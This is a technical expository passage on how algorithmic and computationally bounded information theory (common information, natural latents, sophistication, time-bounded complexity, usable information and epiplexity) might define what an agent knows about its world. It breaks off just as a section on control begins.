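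## Can the theory say what an agent knows, and not only how much?

One explorer may know 300 bits about the northern half of a coast, and another 300 bits about the southern half. Algorithmic mutual information is the same for both, although they know different things. To say what an agent knows, we would like to write out the shared information as a third string, z, that one short program can compute from the agent's state and another from the state of the world. In the earlier example, z is the 300 bits that the agent copied from w.

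The length of the longest such string is called the common information of x and y. It cannot exceed their mutual information, because every string z satisfies

K(z) ≤ K(z|x) + K(z|y) + I(x:y), up to logarithmic errors.

If short programs can compute z from x and from y, the first two terms are close to zero. *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (Romashchenko and Zimand, 2017) uses this inequality. It traces the opposite question, whether the shared bits can always be written out, to Gács and Körner, who showed in 1973 that common information can be far smaller than mutual information.

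### A line and a point

The clearest example uses geometry over a finite field, a finite set of numbers that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by the usual rules, with the result always in the set. In the field of seven numbers, one does ordinary arithmetic and keeps the remainder after division by 7. The line v = 3u + 2 then passes through the point (4, 0), because 3 × 4 + 2 = 14, which has remainder 0.

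Shen (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*, considers a random line and a random point on that line, over a field with 2ⁿ numbers. If n is 1,000, each number takes 1,000 bits. The line is given by its slope s and intercept t, and the point by its coordinates (u, v), so each takes 2,000 bits to describe. Together they take only 3,000, because anyone who has the line and u can calculate v = su + t. The line and the point therefore share 2,000 + 2,000 − 3,000 = 1,000 bits.

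Two overlapping strings can have exactly the same complexities. Let x consist of two patternless 1,000-bit blocks, p and q, and let y consist of q and a third such block, r. Here the shared information is the block q, which a short program can cut out of either string. For a random line and a point on it, however, Shen reports that every string z satisfies

K(z) ≤ 2K(z|x) + 2K(z|y), up to a logarithmic error.

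If z can be computed from the line and from the point with 10 bits of instructions each, then z has at most about 40 bits plus the error term. The line and the point share 1,000 bits of information, but almost none of it can be written down.

A counting argument shows why. If a 1,000-bit z existed for typical pairs, it would sort the lines and points into about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, each with about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points, and a line would usually be in the same group as a point on it. There are about 2³⁰⁰⁰ pairs of a line and a point on it, so each group would contain about 2²⁰⁰⁰ of these pairs. Nearly every line in a group would then pass through nearly every point in it. But two lines meet in at most one point, so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points can form at most about 2¹⁵⁰⁰ of these pairs.

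The three complexities K(x), K(y) and K(x,y) therefore do not determine whether the shared information can be written out. Pairs with the same three complexities can differ in other ways too. *Algebraic Barriers to Halving Algorithmic Information Quantities in Correlated Strings* (2025) describes properties of a typical line and point that depend on whether the field over which they are defined contains a smaller field.

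An agent that stores the line knows that the point lies on it, which narrows the possible points from about 2²⁰⁰⁰ to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But stating this takes 2,000 bits, because the statement has to specify the line. Someone who has only the point cannot reconstruct the statement, since about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines pass through each point. We can therefore express what the agent knows, but only together with 1,000 bits that carry no information about the point.

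Razenshteyn (2011), in *Common information revisited*, studies the gap by looking for a common message and two others, each of which completes it to give one of the strings. For the overlapping strings, the common message is q, and p and r complete it. For the line and the point, the common message could be the line itself, which u completes to give the point. The three messages total 3,000 bits in both cases, but the common message is 1,000 bits long for the overlapping strings and 2,000 for the line and the point.

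The gap also appears in much more ordinary cases. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) explains that in Shannon's setting, two variables have common information only if they contain an identical component, however strongly they are correlated. Suppose a sensor records a long series of fair coin flips and gets 11 percent of them wrong at random. The record and the flips have about half a bit of mutual information per flip, but practically no common information per flip. The same problem arises for the marks that light leaves on a computer's metal case if each bit of the scene leaves one unreliable mark.

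Repetition can restore the common content. If each bit of the scene leaves enough marks, a majority vote among each bit's marks almost certainly recovers the entire scene, even when 40 percent of the marks are wrong. A short program can then compute the scene from the marks, so the scene is the common string.

### Agreeing on a secret in public

Romashchenko and Zimand found that two people can always extract the shared bits if they can communicate. In their setting, Alice has x, Bob has y, and an eavesdropper hears everything they send each other. Alice and Bob want to agree on a secret key, a string that still looks patternless to the eavesdropper, meaning that its complexity given the whole conversation is close to its length.

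If Alice has the line and Bob has the point, she sends him the slope s. Bob calculates the intercept, t = v − su, and they use it as their 1,000-bit key. The eavesdropper has heard only the slope, which contains no information about the intercept.

Romashchenko and Zimand prove that this works for all pairs of strings. The longest secret key that Alice and Bob can agree on with high probability has I(x:y) bits, up to a logarithmic term. Their simplest general method has three steps:

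1. Alice makes a fingerprint of x, each bit of which records whether a random selection of x's bits contains an odd or even number of ones. She sends Bob the fingerprint, which has slightly more than K(x|y) bits, and the selections she used.
2. Bob runs all programs of up to K(x|y) bits on y in parallel until one prints a string with the same fingerprint. Fewer than 2^(K(x|y)+1) strings are candidates, so the match is almost certainly x.
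3. Both now have x. They make another fingerprint of it, using new random selections that Alice has also announced, and keep this one as the key. It has K(x) − K(x|y) bits, which is the mutual information.

Alice and Bob cannot produce a longer key by communicating. Without communication, the limit follows from the inequality for common information. When they do communicate, they calculate each message from what they already have, and Romashchenko and Zimand show that such messages do not increase the information their strings share. An outside string could raise the limit, just as a one-time pad's key makes two unrelated strings informative about each other.

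The method assumes that Alice and Bob know the complexities of their strings and of the pair, and it can take an enormous amount of time. In an improved version, they send only about as many bits as the smaller of K(x|y) and K(y|x), which is 1,000 for the line and the point. If they use public random bits, any protocol that always sends a fixed percentage less than this will produce an almost useless key for some pairs of strings.

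*Communication Complexity of the Secret Key Agreement in Algorithmic Information Theory* (2020) calls the physical meaning of mutual information "elusive" but accepts the secret key as an operational meaning. The theorem confirms that the number of shared bits measures something real even when nobody can write those bits out in advance. It does not identify what the agent knows, because the key depends on which messages Alice and Bob exchange. If Alice had sent the intercept instead, the slope would have been the key. Applying the theorem to an agent and a coastline would also require two people to exchange the messages, one with a description of the agent and the other with a description of the coast.

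### Separating structure from noise

Even when a common string exists, it may combine things an agent has understood with details it has only recorded. Flint was worried about a robot vacuum with a model of human psychology, not one with a large collection of videos. Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate the structure in a string from its accidental details. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) reconstructs the idea from abstracts, a photograph of a blackboard and other people's recollections.

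Suppose someone tosses a biased coin a million times, and about two thirds of the tosses come up heads. One can describe the sequence of tosses in two parts. The first is the number of heads, which takes about 20 bits. The second is the sequence's position in a list of all sequences with that many heads, which takes about 918,000 bits. The total is close to the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence. The set of all sequences with that many heads captures the structure, and the position in the list is noise.

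In general, a model of x is a finite set S that contains x, and the two-part description has K(S) + log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the size of the smallest model, measured by its logarithm, that one can specify with k bits:

H_k(x) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ k }.

The set of all million-toss sequences is a poor model of the biased coin because it gives a description about 82,000 bits too long. The set that contains only x gives a description of optimal length, but then every accidental detail counts as structure. Kolmogorov's approach is therefore to use the simplest set whose two-part description is about as short as K(x), which is called a minimal sufficient statistic. The complexity of this set measures how much structure x has. In 1988 Koppel defined a similar measure, which he called sophistication and described as the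 minimum amount of planning that must have gone into producing the string.

A string of zeros and a patternless string both have low sophistication, the first because it is simple and the second because it is all noise. Semenov and colleagues quote an older survey in which the best model of the *Mona Lisa* would describe the painting "up to brush strokes". If this way of separating structure from noise worked, one could extract the structural part of what an agent shares with its world and call it the agent's understanding.

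A model that fits almost everything prevents this. Let k be the complexity of x, and consider the set of all strings that programs of at most k bits can print within A(k) steps. A is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that only extremely slow programs fail to finish in time. This set has fewer than 2^(k+1) members, so specifying the position of x in it takes about k bits. Describing the set takes only a short fixed program and the number k. The two-part description is therefore almost optimal, although membership in the set shows only that x has a program of at most k bits. If a digital copy of the *Mona Lisa* had a complexity of ten million bits, its structural part could be a short program and a 24-bit number, and the face and the landscape would count as noise.

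Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans, in *The problem of Sophistication*, call this underfitting and find that it affects every known version of sophistication. They also describe the opposite problem, overfitting. The usual definition of sophistication accepts all models whose descriptions are within a fixed number of bits of the optimum, then chooses the simplest. Changing the universal machine shifts the description lengths by a constant, which is enough to move models across that threshold. On some machines the almost universal model is always chosen, so ordinary strings have practically no structure, while on others only the set {x} has a short enough description, so everything in x counts as structure.

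Changing the machine changes mutual information by at most a constant, but it can change sophistication by almost the entire complexity of the string. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) finds that a small change in the threshold can also have a large effect on sophistication. It discusses coarse sophistication, a variant that replaces the threshold with a penalty for extra length. The penalty makes the measure more stable but does not prevent underfitting. *Two problems for sophistication* (Bloem et al., 2015) concludes that it may be impossible to measure sophistication objectively.

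*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that mathematicians have proved that strings with high sophistication exist but cannot point to a single example. Ordinary random processes almost never produce one, because a random sample from a simple distribution almost always has a simple model that fits it well, as Vereshchagin and Shen show in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016). In *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024), Epstein proves that a string can have high sophistication only if it shares a lot of information with the halting sequence, which records which programs eventually stop. Levin's Independence Postulate implies that no such string occurs in nature.

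Epstein concludes that one can separate structure from noise only by restricting which models are allowed. For example, one might allow only models in which the probability of each bit depends on the few bits before it. This excludes the almost universal model, but someone has to choose the restriction, and a different choice would give a different account of what the agent understands.

### Natural latents

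In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed looking for structure across several strings instead of within one. Suppose that four 2,000-bit strings start with the same patternless 1,000-bit block and continue with 1,000 unrelated bits each. The block is what they have in common, and the other bits are noise. Wentworth and Lorell call a string Λ a natural latent over x₁, …, xₙ if it meets two conditions:

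- Mediation: Λ and the additional strings φ₁, …, φₙ are together nearly the shortest description from which the machine can print every xᵢ, using only Λ and φᵢ for each one.
- Redundancy: for each xᵢ separately, Λ and some additional string φ′ᵢ are together nearly the shortest description of that xᵢ.

"Nearly" allows an excess of ε bits for mediation and ε′ bits for redundancy. In terms of complexity, the conditions mean that

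K(Λ) + K(x₁|Λ) + … + K(xₙ|Λ) ≈ K(x₁, …, xₙ), and K(Λ|xᵢ) ≈ 0 for every i.

Mediation requires Λ to contain everything that any two of the strings share, and redundancy limits it to what all of them share. The 1,000-bit block meets both conditions. With the block as Λ, describing all four strings takes 1,000 + 4 × 1,000 = 5,000 bits, which is their joint complexity, and describing any one of them takes 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 bits.

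The conditions exclude the two bad models that cause trouble for sophistication. If Λ overfits by containing all four strings, it meets the mediation condition but violates redundancy, because describing a single 2,000-bit string would then take 5,000 bits. If Λ underfits, as an empty or almost universal model does, it violates mediation, because each string would still take 2,000 bits and the four would take 8,000 bits instead of 5,000.

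The main theorem concerns a string Λ that meets the mediation condition and a string Λ′ that meets the redundancy condition. It states that a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ:

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x₁, …, xₙ)).

The O means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams that adapt Bayesian networks, a tool from probability theory, to description lengths. One can also derive it from the inequality for common information by supplying Λ to every program:

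K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ K(Λ′|x₁,Λ) + K(Λ′|x₂,Λ) + I(x₁:x₂|Λ), up to logarithmic errors.

The first two terms are small because Λ′ is easy to compute from x₁ and from x₂. The last is small because Λ contains everything that x₁ and x₂ share.

If Λ and Λ′ both meet the two conditions, the theorem applies in both directions, so a short program can compute either one from the other. Two people who look for a natural latent over the same strings will therefore find the same one, though they may write it differently. A small change in the permitted error changes this guarantee only slightly, whereas a small change in the threshold can completely change a string's sophistication.

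To define knowledge, we would take the strings to be the state of the world and the state of the agent. If they have a natural latent, it is a definite answer to what the agent knows. For two strings, redundancy implies K(xᵢ|Λ) ≈ K(xᵢ) − K(Λ), and substituting this into the mediation condition gives K(Λ) ≈ I(x₁:x₂). A natural latent over two strings is therefore a common string that contains all their mutual information. The overlapping strings have one, the block q, but the line and the point do not, and neither do the coin flips and their noisy record.

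### The customer and the bartender

Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to explain how two minds can agree on a category after very few examples. In their example, a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one. The bartender points to a picture on the menu to check, the customer agrees, and the bartender brings the drink the customer expected. Both use Solomonoff induction, so they look for the shortest descriptions of what they observe. If the bartender classified drinks by alcohol content and the customer classified them by color, the customer might point at a blue drink and get a pink one of the same strength.

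In the simplest version, the bar serves only shots of vodka. The bartender and the customer have seen the same shots, x₁, …, xₙ, and each has found a natural latent over them. The bartender makes a new shot by combining his latent with fresh random details. A short program can turn his latent into the customer's, so she can also describe the new shot as her latent plus some noise. The new shot is therefore the kind of thing she expected.

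When there are several kinds of drink, the customer and the bartender each try to divide the drinks into groups. The drinks in each group must have a nonempty natural latent, and the groups must share no information. Among eight drinks, for example, numbers 1, 2, 5 and 7 might form one group, 3 and 4 another, and 6 and 8 a third. If such a division exists, it is unique, because two drinks must be in the same group exactly when they share information, so the customer and the bartender will both find it.

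Sometimes no such division exists. In an example from Romashchenko and Zimand, three people each hold one of three random points on the same line in a finite plane. With 1,000-bit coordinates, each point takes 2,000 bits and any two take 4,000, so no two points share information and each should have its own group. But all three together take only 5,000 bits, because two points determine the line and the third takes only 1,000 more bits to give its position on it. The three groups would therefore share information, which violates the rule. The points cannot form a single group either, because they have no natural latent. The three people can nevertheless agree on a secret key of about 500 bits.

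Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent may not exist. One exists only if any information shared by two of the strings is present in all of them. If x₁ and x₂ share one block while x₂ and x₃ share a different one, there is no natural latent over all three. In most sets of long strings, the strings are unrelated, so their only natural latent is the empty string. Wentworth and Lorell expect the necessary structure to appear in the real world once both minds take their background knowledge into account, but this knowledge must also be shared. One reviewer thought this expectation needed more justification, and suggested that people's categories also depend on what they care about.

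The story also simplifies communication by assuming that the customer and the bartender have seen exactly the same drinks, have already divided the scene into separate drinks, and use the same universal machine. If their machines differed, the permitted errors would grow by the length of an interpreter, which matters little if the drinks have long descriptions and the machines contain no information about them.

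The reviewer also asked for rigorous examples of natural latents or a proof that they exist, and suggested constructing one by taking a complex program as Λ and running it on several long random inputs. This fails if the program xors each input with a stored 1,000-bit key, because the outputs are unrelated random strings and nobody can recover the key from them. It works if the program prints a stored string followed by the input, as in the example of the four strings with the same first block. That example proves that natural latents exist, but not that they are common in nature.

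The theory of natural latents began with probability distributions. Wentworth and Lorell adapted it to description lengths in 2024 but have since returned to the probabilistic version. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two Bayesian agents that make the same predictions about their environment but explain them with different hidden variables. The paper gives conditions that guarantee one agent's hidden variables are a function of the other's. In a post about the paper, also titled *Natural Latents*, they explain that an earlier version allowed the latents to be partly random, which weakened the guarantees. They have since proved that whenever such a latent exists, a deterministic one does too. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a reply, gives a shorter algebraic proof of one of the paper's theorems.

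The 2025 theorem assumes that the agents already agree on a probability distribution over what they observe. To use it to find what information a map contains about a coast, someone would first have to supply that distribution. The 2024 version requires only the two strings and a universal machine.

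## Does an agent know what it could never work out?

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a short program counts the same whether it finishes in a second or runs for longer than the age of the universe. The definition of knowledge based on it therefore allows an agent to know things it has no way to work out.

### Factors and ciphertexts

Suppose someone multiplies two random 1,000-bit primes and tells an agent the product. The primes have a combined complexity of nearly 2,000 bits. A short program can find them from the product by trying every possible divisor, so K(factors|product) is only a few bits, and the agent counts as knowing the factors completely. But the search could take about 2^1000 steps, which no physical computer could carry out. Mathematicians know much faster methods, and nobody has proved how fast the best one could be, but the definition gives the same result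 however long factoring takes.

Another agent has an encrypted copy of a patternless 10,000-bit message, but not the 256-bit key. A program containing the key and the decryption method can print the message from the encrypted text. The method is the same for every message, so it counts as a constant, and K(message|encrypted text) is at most about 256. The agent therefore shares at least about 9,700 bits with the message, although it cannot read any of it.

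Given the key, the agent would gain only about 256 bits of knowledge about the message, compared with about 10,000 for a one-time pad. In practice, either key would take the agent from reading none of the message to reading all of it.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, uses the factoring example to criticize an older theory of knowledge, epistemic logic. In that theory, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible world the agent cannot rule out. Anything that follows from the fact also holds in all those worlds, so the agent knows every consequence of what it knows. Wolpert calls this result, known as logical omniscience, absurd. Earlier attempts to avoid it limited the agent's computing power, let the agent reason illogically, or admitted worlds in which logic fails. Wolpert finds none of them broadly convincing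 and bases his own theory on whether an agent can answer questions correctly.

The algorithmic definition has no set of possible worlds, but a short program that works through the consequences of *a* has a similar effect. Because there are only 2^256 possible keys, the encrypted text implies that the message is one of at most 2^256 candidates out of 2^10,000, and the 9,700 bits measure how many messages this excludes. The text doesn't logically imply which candidate is correct, and because the message has no pattern, the agent couldn't work this out even with unlimited time. With a good cipher, the agent can't even check quickly whether a proposed message is one of the candidates.

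### Counting the running time

Kolmogorov had already proposed a time limit in 1965. Time-bounded complexity considers only programs that finish within t steps:

K^t(x|y) = min { length of p : U(y, p) = x within t steps }.

An agent in state a then knows K^t(w) − K^t(w|a) bits about the world. If t is 2^80 steps, about two weeks' work for a computer that performs 10^18 operations per second, trying every divisor is too slow. A program that contains one of the two primes can still find the other by division, so K^t(factors|product) is at most about 1,000 bits. The agent's knowledge of the factors therefore falls from nearly 2,000 bits to no less than about 1,000.

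Where it falls in that range depends on how hard factoring is. If a fast program needed only 20 bits of extra information to find the factors, the agent could find them quickly by trying all 2^20 possibilities.

Levin's measure, written Kt without the superscript, replaces the fixed limit with a charge for time:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂ t : U(p) = x within t steps }.

Doubling the running time adds one bit. A search of 2^1000 steps adds 1,000 bits, about as many as writing one of the factors into the program would add.

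In 1988 Bennett, who had proposed K as a measure of entropy, instead kept time as a separate quantity. The logical depth of a string is the shortest running time among programs that print it and are at most s bits longer than the shortest such program, for some small s. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because a program that contains them is fast and close to the shortest. If factoring is hard, the factors are deep relative to the product. One could then say that the agent has nearly 2,000 bits of information about the factors but would need an enormous amount of time to extract it.

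These measures improve the factoring case but don't help with the encrypted message. A program that contains the 256-bit key decrypts the message in a fraction of a second, so K^t(message|encrypted text) is still at most about 256. Kt adds perhaps 20 bits for the running time, and the message is shallow relative to the encrypted text. The agent still counts as knowing about 9,700 bits, because the definitions require only that a fast program exists, even if the agent has no way to find it.

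*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Marc Finzi and colleagues, raises the same problem for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. Both K^t and Kt assign the long string a complexity little more than the length of the seed, because a fast program can contain the seed and compute the string from it.

### One-way functions and broken symmetry

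A time limit also breaks the symmetry of information if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. If f is one-way and x is random, a fast algorithm given only f(x) has a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but secure private-key encryption and digital signatures exist if and only if they do.

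Let x be 256 random bits and let y = f(x), where f is a one-way function that turns different inputs into different outputs. Suppose inverting f takes at least 2^200 steps for almost every x, and the time limit is 2^60 steps. A short program can compute y from x, so x provides all 256 bits of y.

For the other direction, suppose a program of m bits could turn y into x within the time limit. An attacker could then run every program of up to m bits on y for 2^60 steps each, apply f to each output, and check whether the result is y. This takes about 2^(m+60) steps, so m must be at least about 140. Within the time limit, y therefore provides at most about 256 − 140 = 116 bits about x.

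An agent that stores x knows everything about a world in state y, but an agent that stores y knows less than half of what there is to know about a world in state x. Without the time limit, both would know 256 bits. Even with time limits on its terms, the formula K(w) + K(a) − K(w,a) would still give 256 bits in both cases, because a single fast program can print x and then compute y. A time-bounded definition of knowledge therefore has to use the conditional form, K^t(w) − K^t(w|a), with the agent's state as the input.

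Luc Longpré and Osamu Watanabe published the general argument in 1995. Oliveira (2026), in *Asymmetry of Information, Cryptography, and Complexity Lower Bounds*, summarizes it for a random x of n bits. If time-bounded information were symmetric up to an error of e bits, about e bits would be enough to recover x from y, and an attacker could invert f in roughly 2^e steps. If the error were proportional to log n, the number of steps would be polynomial in n, which counts as fast. So if one-way functions exist, the error must grow faster than log n.

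Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023), in *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information*, proved the converse, so one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient random process produces pairs of strings for which symmetry of information fails reasonably often. Their main theorem uses a version of time-bounded complexity in which every program can read a shared random string. They also proved a version for programs that make their own random choices, but only with a looser standard of what counts as fast. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) removes the need for that looser standard.

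Hirahara and colleagues also showed that if the relevant one-way functions did not exist, time-bounded conditional complexity would be nearly the same as ordinary conditional complexity for most pairs of strings that an efficient process produces. Whenever a short program could derive one string from the other, a fast program of about the same length could usually do so too. Modern cryptography would no longer be secure, and the factoring problem for the definition of knowledge would mostly disappear.

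Unlike K, K^t is computable, since one can run every program for t steps and see which ones print x, but this is slow. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if every fast algorithm gets K^t wrong for a non-negligible fraction of strings. So if cryptography is secure, no fast algorithm can reliably measure time-bounded knowledge.

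Detlef Ronneburger proved in 2004, without cryptographic assumptions, that symmetry of information fails for Levin's Kt, with an error proportional to the length of the strings. Hu, Manor and Oliveira (2026), in *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations*, extended the result to programs that use random bits, with an error larger than any fixed power of log n for infinitely many lengths n.

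Their proof shows that symmetry would make complexity too easy to estimate. If symmetry held, one could estimate the complexity of an n-bit string by adding the complexity of its first half to that of its second half given the first. Assessing each half by brute force takes about 2^(n/2) steps, compared with 2^n for the whole string. A more careful use of this idea would give an estimation algorithm fast enough to contradict an earlier theorem of Oliveira's.

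For polynomial time limits, the question remained open in October 2026. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, note that an unconditional proof that symmetry fails would resolve longstanding problems in complexity theory. They study programs that can make guesses, which do not count toward the program's length. Such a program can recover x from y by guessing x and checking that f(x) = y, so one-way functions are no longer an obvious source of asymmetry. Goldberg and colleagues prove that if these programs can also use random bits, symmetry holds up to a small error for most pairs that an efficient process produces. They also show that symmetry for all pairs would imply an unlikely collapse of complexity classes.

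An agent that has y can recognize x when shown it, even though it cannot find x. Likewise, the agent with the product can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them. In *Resource Bounded Symmetry of Information Revisited*, Lee and Romashchenko (2005) consider a complexity measure based on recognition: the length of the shortest program that accepts x and rejects every other string. They construct hypothetical worlds in which programs can consult an extra source of answers, and show that symmetry for this measure can fail badly there.

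### Information that a limited reader can use

Shannon's measure has the same trouble with encryption. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them. They replace the unlimited reader with a set V of allowed prediction methods. Each method f in V takes an observation x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every possible value y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average that any allowed method achieves:

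H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[x](y)).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the methods receive no observation. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible method, this is Shannon mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed bell-shaped error, it is proportional to the share of variance that a linear regression explains. Xu and colleagues require that a method can always ignore the observation, so usable information is never negative. Usable information also has a direction, shown by the arrow. For example, when V contains all fast methods, a random x provides far more usable information about f(x) than f(x) provides about x.

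Computation can also create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a reader who can analyze ordinary language but cannot break a cipher. This reader can predict almost nothing from an encrypted text, but a substantial amount once it is decrypted. Shannon's and Levin's laws on processing rule out such a gain in their own measures of information. Flint found it strange that replacing camera images with a model should count as a loss of knowledge, and in terms of usable information it can be a gain. A map can likewise hold more usable information than a go-kart's sensor readings, the difference Thompson had hoped K would capture.

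Xu and colleagues tested the effect of limiting the reader on 20-frame videos of two moving digits. They tried to recover the order of the frames from usable information, measured by how well a neural network could predict one frame from another. This method recovered the order perfectly when the motion was partly random. In a further version, the digits moved by fixed rules, so every pair of frames had the same Shannon mutual information, which therefore could not be used to order them. The network still predicted a frame better from nearby frames, and usable information recovered the order for frames less than nine steps apart.

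Usable information is also practical to estimate. If V is not too complex, the error typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples. In one simulation with variables linked in a tree, about 100 samples were enough to recover the tree, and the method made far fewer mistakes than estimators of Shannon mutual information.

However, the choice of reader can hide information. Xu and colleagues examined methods for removing a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from data about people. On three datasets, the kind of neural network used in training could not extract the attribute from the processed data, but other kinds could. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to the internal states of learning systems, which can contain much information in a form that a given reader cannot use.

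The measure gives a sensible result for the encrypted message if every message has a fresh random key. The prediction method cannot contain the key, because the method is chosen before the key is drawn. If the cipher is secure, no fast method predicts the message much better with the encrypted text than without it, so usable information is close to zero. But if all the messages use one key, the set of all fast methods includes one with that key built in, and usable information rises to about 10,000 bits. To represent an agent without the key, V would have to exclude that method.

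Usable information therefore requires a probability distribution over messages and keys, which K^t does not. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases, which compares the probabilities that the best methods with and without the observation assign to the actual outcome. It is negative when a reader would have done better to ignore the observation. But the distribution still determines which methods are best.

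### Epiplexity

Usable information doesn't separate what a reader has understood from details it has only recorded. Finzi and colleagues try to separate the two with epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Like Kolmogorov's structure function, epiplexity divides a description into a model and the remaining details, but the model must run within a time limit T.

A model P is a program that can both generate samples and calculate the probability of any given outcome within the limit. For a random variable X, let P* be the model that minimizes

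length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

Epiplexity, S_T(X), is the length of P* and measures the structure that an observer could learn within the time limit. Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the average number of bits needed to specify X using P* and measures what looks random to that observer. The time limit excludes the almost universal model that undermined sophistication, because that model would take far too long to run.

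A secure pseudorandom generator can stretch a 256-bit seed to 10,000 bits. Its output has a Shannon entropy of 256 bits and a K^t of about the same size. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy of such output is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to zero. To these observers, the string looks like 10,000 coin flips, with no structure to learn. They also prove that for a one-way function f that only rearranges its inputs, the total time-bounded entropy of x and f(x) depends on which the observer predicts first.

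The theory also addresses learning without new observations. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned superhuman chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. The rules and the learning method fit into a short program, so by Kolmogorov's measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing, although its neural network stores megabytes of information. Finzi and colleagues consider this a sign that the older theories leave out something important.

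Finzi and colleagues tested epiplexity on rows of black and white cells, where a fixed rule sets each cell's next color based only on its current color and those of its two neighbors. They trained language models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps from a random starting state. Rule 15 produced simple repeating behavior that the models soon learned to predict, so epiplexity and the remaining entropy were both low. Rule 30 produced results that the models could not predict at all, so the entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was negligible. Rule 54 produced a mixture of repeating and unpredictable behavior, and the models kept learning as they were given more computing power.

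An observer with less computing power may need to learn more. In another experiment with rule 54, models with limited computing power had to learn about recurring patterns and their collisions, and epiplexity at first rose with computation. Beyond a certain point, a model that applied the rule one step at a time became the better choice, and because this model is short, epiplexity dropped abruptly. High epiplexity therefore doesn't always mean that an observer can predict more.

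In another experiment, models trained on chess games had a harder prediction task when they saw the final position before the moves than when they saw the moves first, and they acquired more epiplexity. After further training, both groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the models that had seen the position first were much better at judging which side had the advantage. Internet text had more epiplexity than chess games or small images when all three were compared at 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. The images had the most information in total, but over 99 percent of it was random detail.

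This is relevant to Flint's robot vacuum, since a collection of videos could contain a lot of information but little epiplexity. But epiplexity describes the best model of the data within a time limit, whereas Flint wanted to know what the vacuum itself had learned. To include an agent's state a, one can use the conditional versions that Finzi and colleagues define and calculate H_T(W) − H_T(W|a), where W is the uncertain state of the world. This calculation requires someone to supply a distribution for W.

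The simplest way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network and add up the amount by which its prediction error exceeds its final error throughout training. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method is not rigorous, because it relies on the symmetry of information, which fails under a time limit. Their more rigorous method trains a second network on samples generated by the first and is typically two to ten times slower. The simple method usually gives an estimate several times larger than the rigorous one, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

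### Who sets the limit?

A time limit or a set of allowed methods is another choice somebody has to make, but unlike an observer's prior, it can come from the agent. A robot whose processor performs 10^12 operations per second can carry out about 2^52 operations in an hour, whatever anyone believes about the world. The kind of computer also matters. A large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, so an agent with one would know the factors of a product that an agent with an ordinary computer could not factor.

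The robot's hardware doesn't determine how long it may think. In a century it could carry out about 2^71 operations and factor some numbers that it could not factor in an hour. Whether it knows the factors depends on the deadline, which one might take from the decision the robot faces. In Levin's Kt, going from an hour to a century increases the time term by only about 20 bits.

Objects without a processor are harder to handle. The map on Flint's sinking ship cannot compute anything, so its own computing power provides no useful limit. Someone has to specify a reader, because the map contains different amounts of usable information for a sailor and for a person who has never seen a map.

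The encrypted message is a more serious difficulty. K^t and Kt apply to individual strings without a prior, but they still give the agent about 9,700 bits. Usable information and time-bounded entropy give it almost none, but only by averaging over random keys. Under epiplexity's definition, if the string is single and known, the best model can contain the key, and the original problem returns.

One could avoid the average by setting an upper limit on Kt. Suppose an agent can carry out 2^80 steps. If it can work out a string z from what it already has, a short program can simulate the agent and print z, so Kt(z|a) is at most about 80 plus a constant. The Kt of the 10,000-bit message is far above this limit because even K(message|encrypted text) is typically about 256. The Kt of the factors is also above it if finding them takes many more than 2^80 steps. This test uses the agent's computing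 power and needs no distribution.

But the ceiling is too crude to replace a measure of shared information. Every string much shorter than 80 bits passes, even if the agent knows nothing about it, because a program can contain the string itself. A noisy record fails even when it is useful. If the agent's copy of a patternless 1,000-bit string, like the marks on the computer's metal case, has 11 percent of its bits wrong, correcting it takes roughly 500 bits, which puts the whole string out of reach. The agent would get no credit for that string, although it could answer questions about single bits correctly 89 percent of the time.

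## Must an agent that controls its world share information with it?

Some agents never describe the world but still control part of it, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. If successful control required an agent to share information with the world, we could infer from the agent's behavior that it knows something, without reading its memory.

### Two older principles

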